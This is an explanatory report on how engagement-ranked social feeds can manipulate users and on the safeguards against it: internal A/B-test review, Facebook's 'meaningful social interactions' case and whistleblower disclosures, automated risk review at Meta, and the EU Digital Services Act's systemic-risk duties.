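# Safeguards against engagement-driven manipulation on social platforms: internal review, external audit and regulatory options

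## How ranking for engagement works and when it becomes manipulation

Social media platforms such as X, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube carry far more posts than anyone could look at, so each uses a recommender system, which is software that chooses what each user sees and in what order. These systems rank posts mainly by engagement, meaning measurable actions such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing and returning to the app. Platforms can record engagement cheaply and within seconds, and they earn money from it. But someone can watch forty short videos in a row and wish they had stopped after five, and their engagement data can look the same as that of someone who enjoyed all forty.

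Engagement-driven manipulation means raising engagement by exploiting impulses or weaknesses that users would not endorse on reflection. Companies, regulators, outside researchers and courts have all tried to guard against it, with methods ranging from internal product reviews to lawsuits. How well these methods can work depends a good deal on how the feed ranks posts.

### How a platform assembles a feed

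Most platforms keep their ranking code secret, but in August 2026 X (formerly Twitter) published the working code of its "For You" feed, including the live weights. It has kept releasing updates. Antipov (2026) explained the August release to Russian readers in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

X builds a new feed each time a user requests one. One component, Thunder, fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, search for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and Phoenix narrows millions of possible posts to a small set. Before scoring any posts, X removes duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

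For each remaining post, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions. These include liking, replying to or reposting the post, following its author, copying its link and lingering on it, as well as negative actions such as muting the author, reporting the post or pressing "Not interested". The network is a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, and X (2026) says in the code's documentation that it is adapted from the language model Grok-1. Such personalized estimates require profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's interests or traits.

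The system then turns the estimates into one number:

score = Σ w_k · P(action k)

Here P(action k) is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, w_k is the weight that people at the company have chosen for that action, and Σ means the sum over all the actions. This sum is the ranking objective, the quantity the recommender system maximises.

An invented example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10. Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. Post B ranks higher, though it is less than half as likely to get a like.

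X's own weights from August 2026 have the same ten-to-one ratio between replies and likes:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

With these numbers, post B still scores higher, by 0.17 to 0.10. It loses that lead if the predicted share of viewers who press "Not interested" is two in a thousand higher for B than for A, since 0.002 × 43.2 is about 0.09. Some readers of the code concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. The predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower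 than that of a like, so with a small weight it would barely affect the score.

X adjusts the ranking after it scores the posts. It multiplies the score of posts from strangers by 0.75, marks down repeated posts by the same author, and finally spreads similar posts apart. It also lifts some posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The user's response to the feed then shapes later predictions for that user and for people with similar habits. According to Antipov, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, which makes organised mass reporting less effective.

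These weights change over time. Twitter first published a formula of this kind in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the file had already changed once since its release. Mick, a user who reads the releases with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the "Not interested" penalty went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in a release soon after 24 November, by which time a like weighed 0.708. His figures need checking against the code. The list of predictions is changing too. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

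Published code also leaves a large gap. Earlier versions of X's algorithm had some political preferences written into the source code, where a reader could find them, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute. Any such preference is now inside the trained network, which learned it from what drew attention in the past.

### What makes influence manipulative

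A feed serves someone's real interest if it offers them a long video on bridge-building and they are glad they watched it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

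A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. In the technical sense Carroll and colleagues use, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. The term distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident and does not imply that the software has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is changing them. On one account they discuss, an action harms a person if that person would on balance have been better off without it.

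Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) doubt that the distinction is so clear, because a guilt trip can manipulate someone without hiding anything. Social feeds seem similar, since many people keep watching even though they know autoplay exists to make them do so.

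Intent is an equally difficult test, because the result can occur without anyone at the company having wanted it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, suggests considering the designers' intentions or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. It counts staying on a platform against one's own wishes as a harm even when the only consequence is undone laundry, because the hours can add up to years.

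A test of endorsement on reflection considers whether a person, after thinking it over, would approve of what moved them. It avoids both difficulties because it doesn't require showing that anyone concealed anything or meant harm. Some such condition is necessary because influence alone is far too broad a criterion. Carroll and colleagues point out that software which picks maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless otherwise. They suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they would want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. This would still involve value judgements, since a platform should not serve every wish its users express, and some of those wishes conflict with its income.

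### Three routes to manipulation

**Impulses that users do not endorse.** Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gets value from each item until it has had enough, and then would rather be elsewhere. The impulsive side responds only to the item on the screen, and whenever that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective side can decide anything. The platform observes only how long the session lasts.

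To illustrate these assumptions with invented numbers, suppose an item is worth 1.5 to the user's reflective side while that side still wants more, and nothing afterwards. The time each item takes is worth 1, and the user wants ten items on average. If an item triggers the impulsive side with probability p, the user then consumes an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items.

- With p at 0.5, that is one unwanted item. The session runs to 11 items and leaves the user 4 ahead.
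- With p at 0.8, there are four unwanted items. The session grows to 14 and the gain drops to 1.
- Had the platform instead kept p at 0.5 and found material of which the user wanted 13 items, the session would also have run to 14, with a gain of 5.5.

The two 14-item sessions look identical in an experiment that compares session lengths. If p rises to 0.85, the user expects to be worse off for opening the app and stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts. Their hypothetical company only wants users to be happy, but it still goes wrong because it assumes that what users do is what they want.

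Addictive design acts on the same weakness through features outside the ranking formula that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. In the model, the effect of such a feature depends on the content it delivers, just as automatic refills do less damage with salad than with chips.

**Preferences that shift over time.** A system can also raise engagement by changing what people want. In Carroll and colleagues' causal diagram, the post a user sees now alters the user's state, which determines how much engagement later posts can get. A system that maximises total engagement over many steps therefore has an incentive to move users towards states in which they are easier to predict or keep engaged. X's published score covers one post at a time, which leaves less room for this. But a company that keeps retraining and tuning a short-term ranker,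 and keeps whichever version gets the most engagement, may still push users towards those states more slowly.

Changes in ranking can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences, but the evidence of harmful drift is thinner. Showing such drift requires estimating how the user would have changed without the recommender, and it is unclear whether that means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. The rabbit hole effect is a simpler pattern, in which a platform repeatedly recommends similar, potentially harmful content because the user engaged with it before. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, from November 2026, is about this effect.

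**Rewards for creators who provoke.** The basic formula gives an furious reply the same credit as a grateful one, so posts that start fights spread, which gives people who want an audience a reason to write them. Leibniz-HBI argues that populist and right-wing accounts collect a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and disinformation. An audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to opposing groups.

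Creators study the incentives, and Mick's thread is a guide for them, with long lists of what gains and loses points. X has begun to push back by labeling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to the documentation Mick quotes, predicted replies to such a post add nothing to its ranking score, though he could not confirm that X had put that rule into effect. Other platforms have made similar fixes, and Carroll and colleagues take the need to mark down clickbait and angry posts as some evidence that ranking systems had learned to exploit them.

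### Does behaviour show what people want?

Defenders of engagement ranking can answer that surveys are a worse guide than behavior to what people want. Someone who tells a researcher that they want sober, balanced reporting may be describing the person they would like to be. Clicking and watching take time, and people do them when no researcher is asking questions. This argument assumes that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference.

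In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) report evidence for both sides. They had 898 people rate news posts by how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they ideally would want to, and trained models to predict both ratings. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants one article, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal picks differed. Of those given the "actual" pick, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those given the "ideal" pick. They also enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). So compulsion alone does not explain the appeal of the tempting articles, and a feed that withheld them would take away some real pleasure.

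Yet readers of the "ideal" pick felt better off afterwards (3.91 against 3.20) and were more likely to think their time was well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay more for the service and slightly more likely to say they would use it again. These are also survey answers, and about a single article, so a firm believer in revealed preference could fairly object to them. Results over months of daily scrolling might favor the "ideal" pick more or less.

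Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 for *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the users had stated. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match). The algorithm's promotion of some of those posts over others correlated slightly negatively with users' values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

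Users' actions suggest a reason. Their likes and reposts were in line with their stated values, but their replies hardly were, and Democrats' replies leaned against their values. Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. People may be replying to argue, and then being shown more of what they argue with. Epstein and colleagues say this loop still needs a causal test. Their engagement data are also thin, covering 961 actions by 149 people. Only about 65 of the actions (6.8%) were replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found people more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts do not support this.

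These results shift the dispute from behaviour versus surveys to quick reactions versus deliberate choices. Following an account, quitting an app and setting a time limit are also behaviour, and such deliberate acts often contradict what people's scrolling suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. One need not share that assumption to accept that a quick reaction is weak evidence of what someone wants. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of the psychology, recommends asking people in advance and in general terms, when they are not scrolling. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which records an industry workshop, favours wider use of surveys about individual posts. With either method, the standard is still the user's own, which considerably weakens the charge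 of paternalism.

### What a safeguard has to do

A safeguard has to detect the harm, change the system and make the company act even when that hurts its business. Engagement figures alone are not enough to detect the harm, since a session of 14 items looks the same whether the user wanted ten of them or thirteen. Changing the system may mean changing a weight, a predicted action or a feature such as autoplay. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the articles that left people better off drew 12 percentage points fewer readers, and a company that depends on engagement has reason to resist that trade-off. It also has reason to resist detection, and Carroll and colleagues observe that platforms rarely give outsiders permission to run studies that might embarrass them.

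## Harm review inside the company

Platforms can run studies on their own products that they rarely let outsiders run. Staff can show different feeds to different users and compare the results before releasing a change to everyone. How well this protects users depends on what staff measure and who can stop a launch.

### How a company tests and approves a change

The standard tool is the A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to two groups, then gives one group the new version of the feed and leaves the other on the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too big to be noise should come from the change. Most tests last days or weeks. To catch slower effects, a company can withhold a change, or a whole year's changes, from a small share of users for months after everyone else has received them. This long-running control group is also called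 a holdout.

Often the measures disagree, and someone has to decide which ones count. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify handles this. Success metrics are those the change is meant to improve. Guardrail metrics must not worsen by more than a small margin, whatever the change does for engagement. Deterioration metrics trigger an alarm if there is clear evidence of a decline, and quality metrics check that the experiment itself worked. In the paper's example, a team tries to increase minutes of music played, with podcast minutes as the guardrail and app crashes among the deterioration metrics. The team should release the change only if a success metric clearly improves, every guardrail passes and no alarm goes off.

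Guardrail and deterioration metrics put the burden of proof on different people. With a guardrail metric, the team that wants to launch must show that any decline is smaller than the margin, whereas with a deterioration metric, whoever objects must show that there is a decline. When there is too little data to show either, the change fails the guardrail test but passes the deterioration test.

Adding guardrails also makes it harder for a harmless change to pass. Suppose a change is harmless and each of five guardrails has an 80% chance of confirming this. If the five results are independent, the change clears all of them only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this when they plan an experiment, which generally means including more users, so a product team in a hurry may prefer fewer guardrails. And a guardrail only protects what someone chose to measure.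 Counting podcast minutes and crashes, for example, gives little indication of whether listeners were glad they kept listening.

On a social platform, the results typically go to a launch meeting along with the opinion of an integrity or safety team, which studies problems such as misinformation, bullying and compulsive use. A product manager then decides whether to launch the change, or a senior executive does if the change is large.

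### One experiment, five decision rules

In this invented example, a company tests a ranking model that is better at choosing the next video. Time spent rises by 1.2%, with little statistical doubt. The company also surveys 20,000 users of each model, and 20.0% of the old model's users and 20.6% of the new model's say they stayed longer than they wanted. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.2 to +1.4 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no harm and with more than twice the estimated harm. In an app with 100 million users, an increase of 0.6 points would be 600,000 more people staying longer than they wanted.

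| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The product team decides on time spent alone | Launch |
| The safety team can veto the change if it proves harm | Launch, because the increase is not statistically significant |
| The safety team can veto the change unless the product team proves that the increase is below 1 point | No launch, because the interval reaches 1.4 |
| An executive adds the measures up, treating 1% more time as worth 1 survey point | Launch, because 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6 |
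| The board blocks any change with an expected harm above 0.5 points | No launch, because the expected harm is 0.61 |

More data would not end the disagreement. With 80,000 respondents in each group and the same estimate, the interval would narrow to between roughly 0.2 and just under 1 point. The safety team could then prove harm and veto the change. But under the third rule, the product team could prove that the harm is below 1 point, and the change would launch.

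The board's rule in the table comes from a proposal by Meta employees, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*. They calculate the expected loss from a change as

expected loss = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

where m is the estimated effect (negative if the change does harm), s is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With m = −0.6 and s = 0.4, the result is 0.61. It is slightly more than 0.6 because the formula counts every possible harm and gives no credit for the chance that the change helps. Noisier data raise the expected loss. Under the common practice of passing any change whose confidence interval includes zero, noisier data make approval easier.

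Alcain and colleagues compared their rule with a committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, 14 of which it had launched and three of which it had blocked. With a limit of 1% expected loss, the rule matched all 17 decisions. When they left out each case in turn and predicted it from the rest, the rule matched all the launches and two of the three refusals. The sample is small, and agreement with the committee doesn't show that the committee was right. The rule is also meant for "neutral" launches, such as software migrations, that nobody expects to move the main metrics. Its examples of "non-negotiable health metrics" are delays and server errors, which measure the health of the system rather than of its users. Still, the same calculation would work for a survey about regretted time if a board wanted to set a limit on it.

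*AgentX* (2026), a technical report by engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes AI agents that propose, program and test changes to the company's feed. Over three weeks, three such agent systems turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes, which raised time spent in the app by 0.561%. The guardrail is mainly a composite score that weighs several business objectives against each other. Severe deterioration blocks a launch, but a change that does moderate damage can go ahead through an "exception review" if it improves the main metric enough.

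### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of internal review concerns a change Facebook made to its News Feed in 2018. Most of what the public knows about it comes from company documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

During 2017 people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He said he expected time spent to fall, and at the end of that month Fortune (2018) reported that feed changes had reduced it by roughly 5%. Facebook was therefore willing to give up some viewing time, as critics of engagement ranking often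 ask platforms to do, but it replaced that time with another kind of engagement.

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without any text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then applied multipliers depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the weights, it had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries. Respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT.

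Before any multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two substantial comments would score 160. A post about race with 10 likes and 20 substantial comments would score 610, even if all 20 were insults.

The change succeeded by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

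In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had a business interest, since the change had hurt publishers' traffic, but political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the algorithm. Parties have reasons to blame Facebook for their tone. The company's data scientists had separate evidence that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

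Staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are not friends or followers of the original author. Others focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that promoted a post if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020.

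In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other content and more countries. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The safety team therefore had to show that its fix would not hurt engagement, as measured by MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

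The weight on the "angry" emoji shows that this tradeoff was sometimes smaller than managers feared. Before the new formula launched, an employee asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to headlines that implied anger got a special bonus, since "love" and "haha" got the same weight. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, more than two years after the formula launched. Nieman Lab (2021), citing the Washington Post, reports that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity did not change.

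Some fixes were too weak to work. Facebook could cut a harmful post's ranking score in half, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and could still reach the top of a feed after the cut.

### The disclosures and Meta's reply

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation and later on counter-espionage, left Facebook in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and to Congress. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she accused the company of consistently resolving conflicts between profit and safety in favour of profit.

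The documents support some of Haugen's claims better than others. According to the hearing transcript in CNN's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before Senate* (2021), she said Zuckerberg had refused to remove downstream MSI, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had "any impact" on the overall metric. Stepanov's memo uses the milder phrase "material tradeoff", and Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Haugen also suggested that executives protected MSI because employees' bonuses depended on it, but she told the senators this was only her interpretation. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary* reported the link to bonuses without that qualification, and also noted that Zuckerberg had disputed claims about how the company rewards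 its staff.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, rejected the whole account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), its head of global affairs called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that the newspaper had quoted selectively, that some proposed fixes would do more harm than the problem, and that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that any algorithm risks promoting some harmful content and that the integrity team exists to deal with this. A spokesman pointed out that political divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

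Clegg is right that a company can't adopt every idea its researchers propose, and Facebook did adopt some. But he doesn't mention downstream MSI or explain what drawback of the fix would have been worse than the misinformation it reduced. The only drawback in Stepanov's account is a lower MSI score.

### Automated review at Meta

Meta also reviews planned changes before launch for risks to privacy, children and society. Until recently, human reviewers did nearly all of this work, and a product team could not launch without their approval. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. According to internal documents they obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system that lists risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms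 that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues" and that it audits the system's decisions. Yet according to the documents, the company was considering automating decisions about youth risk, AI safety and integrity, the category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and data in the EU were to remain with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

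There is a good case for some automation, as human reviewers can't keep up with the number of changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each human-submitted change at Meta more than doubled in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Meta's automated code reviewer has handled more than 535,000 changes. Developers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused a fiftieth as many technical incidents. The system selects low-risk changes, so it should have a better record. These figures also measure whether software breaks, so a feed that keeps people up until two in the morning would not count as a failure.

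Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that AI could help reduce duplicated work, provided that people check it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried about self-assessment. He said that product managers are not experts in these risks, that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the campaign group EPIC, argues that AI is altogether unsuited to the task. Meta has published no error rates that would settle the matter, such as how often human auditors overrule the system or how often it clears a product that later does harm.

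Readers can easily confuse this with a separate plan for content moderation, where staff judge individual posts, because the 90% figure appears in both stories. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that AI already did half of the moderation work by June 2026.

Companies have also cut their review teams. Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team after the 2020 US election and spread its duties across other departments. Haugen testified that six months later, everyone in her group of seven, most of whom came from that team, left the group within six weeks. Meta disbanded Krieger's former team in 2022. According to press reports, it cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 and cited automation. Australia's online safety regulator reported in 2024 that the number of trust and safety engineers at X fell by 80% after Elon Musk bought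 the company.

Platforms also describe their internal reviews in the yearly risk reports that EU law requires. Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Meta now calls the EU's guidelines on protecting minors "fully integrated" into its process. They caution that such reports do not settle whether users are safe.

### Why internal warnings lose

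Pay is the most obvious explanation, even if Haugen's account of the bonuses is wrong, because a company can create the problem without tying bonuses to MSI. If it promotes people for launching products quickly, as Krieger describes, then a reviewer who delays a launch hurts colleagues' chances of promotion, and the users who benefit from the delay will never know about it.

A less obvious weakness of internal review is that harm is harder to measure than engagement. Engagement results arrive within days, while a user may take a year to conclude that an app is bad for them. In the 2018 case, publishers and political parties also wrote angrier posts, which people in the A/B test's control group saw too. Comparing the two groups would miss much of that harm, even with a holdout lasting a year. Comparing whole countries or isolated communities could do better, but it takes longer and gives noisier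 results.

Small harms can also add up. If each of 20 changes increases the share of people who regret their time on the platform by 0.2 percentage points, each may pass its own test while the total reaches 4 points. Comparing users who received all 20 changes with a holdout group that received none would reveal the total. Alcain and colleagues describe a related problem, in which teams keep trying variants until one passes by luck.

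A company can miss other harms if it counts rule-breaking content but doesn't ask users what happened to them. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram, told the US Senate in November 2023 that Meta tracked how much rule-breaking content people saw. Teenagers his team surveyed about their own experiences reported far more unwanted sexual advances and bullying than Meta's figures suggested.

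Internal research also creates legal risk, because a researcher's written finding that a feature harms children can end up in a newspaper or in court. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted and altered research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on youth safety and other social issues in that division since 2022, but that number doesn't show which questions the researchers were allowed to ask. *Measuring Risk*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in February 2026, compared Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments with internal documents from US litigation and found significant gaps between the protections the companies described and how well those protections worked.

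### Remedies

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, is meant to make the reviewers more independent. It applies to very large online platforms, which the European Commission designates as such because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function that is separate from its operational business and has enough authority, staff and access to the board to do its job. The head of compliance reports directly to the board, can warn it about risks, and cannot be dismissed without the board's approval. The board must review the company's approach to those risks at least once a year.

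Had Article 41 applied at the April 2020 meeting, Stepanov's team would have had an ally who could bypass the product managers, but no one would have gained a veto. The compliance head can warn the board, but the board can still side with the chief executive. At Meta, the chief executive also chairs the parent company's board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The board responsible under the DSA is probably the Irish subsidiary's, which is even further removed from the people who design the feed.

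The record so far is not encouraging. Article 41 has applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023. Nearly three years later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta can still contest that finding. If it stands, Meta's assessment was inadequate even with an independent compliance function in place.

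Article 41 would be more effective if the compliance head could delay a launch until the board had voted on it in writing. Boards would dislike voting often, so the power would have to be limited to changes that are large or exceed a harm limit set in advance. It could also delay improvements, including safety fixes.

Whistleblower protection helps when the board already knows and does nothing. A 2019 EU directive forbids retaliation against workers who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including consumer and data protection. In 2024 the Commission opened a channel for insiders to report DSA breaches anonymously. In the US, Haugen could rely on protections for people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, which is partly why her complaints dealt with whether Facebook had misled investors. Someone who reports a lawful but manipulative feature may have much weaker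 protection. Contracts can also restrict what insiders say. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, to stop promoting her memoir because of a non-disparagement agreement, though she testified to the Senate the next month.

Even when whistleblowers are well protected, their disclosures come late. The public learned of the April 2020 decision 17 months afterwards, and only because one employee had copied the relevant files. Leaks are also selective, as Clegg complained, and the company holds the documents needed for a full account.

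A duty to keep and disclose experiments would answer that complaint, because regulators would see all of them. The DSA imposes part of this duty by requiring platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. These documents can include data from tests of their algorithms. Platforms have no general duty to register an experiment before it begins or to report every result. Many drug trials, by contrast, must be registered in advance so that a company cannot hide the ones that go badly.

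For feeds, a company could record the harm measures and acceptable limits before each major test, then file the results and the name of the person who made the decision. In the example where 20.6% of users regretted their time, a regulator could then see that the safety team had objected and which rule had overridden the objection. Haugen asked for something similar in 2021, a dedicated oversight body whose staff would know how to interpret such experiments. That expertise is a constraint, because a large platform runs far more tests than any regulator could study, and AI agents are adding to the number. A duty to disclose only existing research could also backfire, because a company's safest course would be to do less research. The duty would therefore have to include measuring certain harms.

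## The EU's systemic-risk duties and their enforcement

Before an independent compliance officer can warn a board about a harmful feature, someone has to find out whether the feature does harm, and the DSA makes the company responsible for this. Articles 34 and 35 require each very large online platform to identify and reduce harms that its service may cause, and Article 42 requires it to publish the results. The European Commission can demand the evidence and fine a company that fails to meet these duties.

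In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-based feeds. A preliminary finding is a formal statement of a suspected breach, which the company can contest. As of November, none of these findings had led to a final decision.

### What the companies must do

A systemic risk, in the DSA's sense, arises from the design, working or use of a very large service and belongs to one of four categories. In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), these are:

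- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

Compulsive scrolling fits best in the last category, and also concerns children's rights when the user is a minor. But Articles 34 and 35 do not mention addiction, autoplay or engagement. The nearest reference is in the law's preamble. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* points out that recital 83 mentions interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own.

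A company must examine how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data influence these risks. It must also consider deliberate abuse, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. It therefore has to explain what part its feed played in spreading a harmful video, and can't hold the creator solely responsible.

The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies a company that its platform counts as very large, and further assessments are due at least once a year after that. The Commission designated TikTok on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), so TikTok's first assessment was due that August. Companies must also assess the risks before they launch any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. The DSA does not define "critical",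 so the company makes the first judgement about whether a new feature needs an assessment.

Article 35 then requires mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and fit the specific risk. It lists eleven kinds, including redesigning the interface, testing and adapting recommender systems, adding parental controls and raising awareness. None is compulsory, so a company may publish advice instead of changing its ranking formula, but it fails to meet the standard if the advice doesn't reduce the risk. The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta depend heavily on the requirement that measures be effective.

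Article 42 obliges companies to publish their risk assessment and mitigation measures within three months of receiving their annual independent audit report. The public therefore sees the results late. TikTok's 2025 report, for example, came out that November, but some of its figures end in March. Companies may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users from the published version, but the Commission gets the full one.

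### How TikTok rated its own feed

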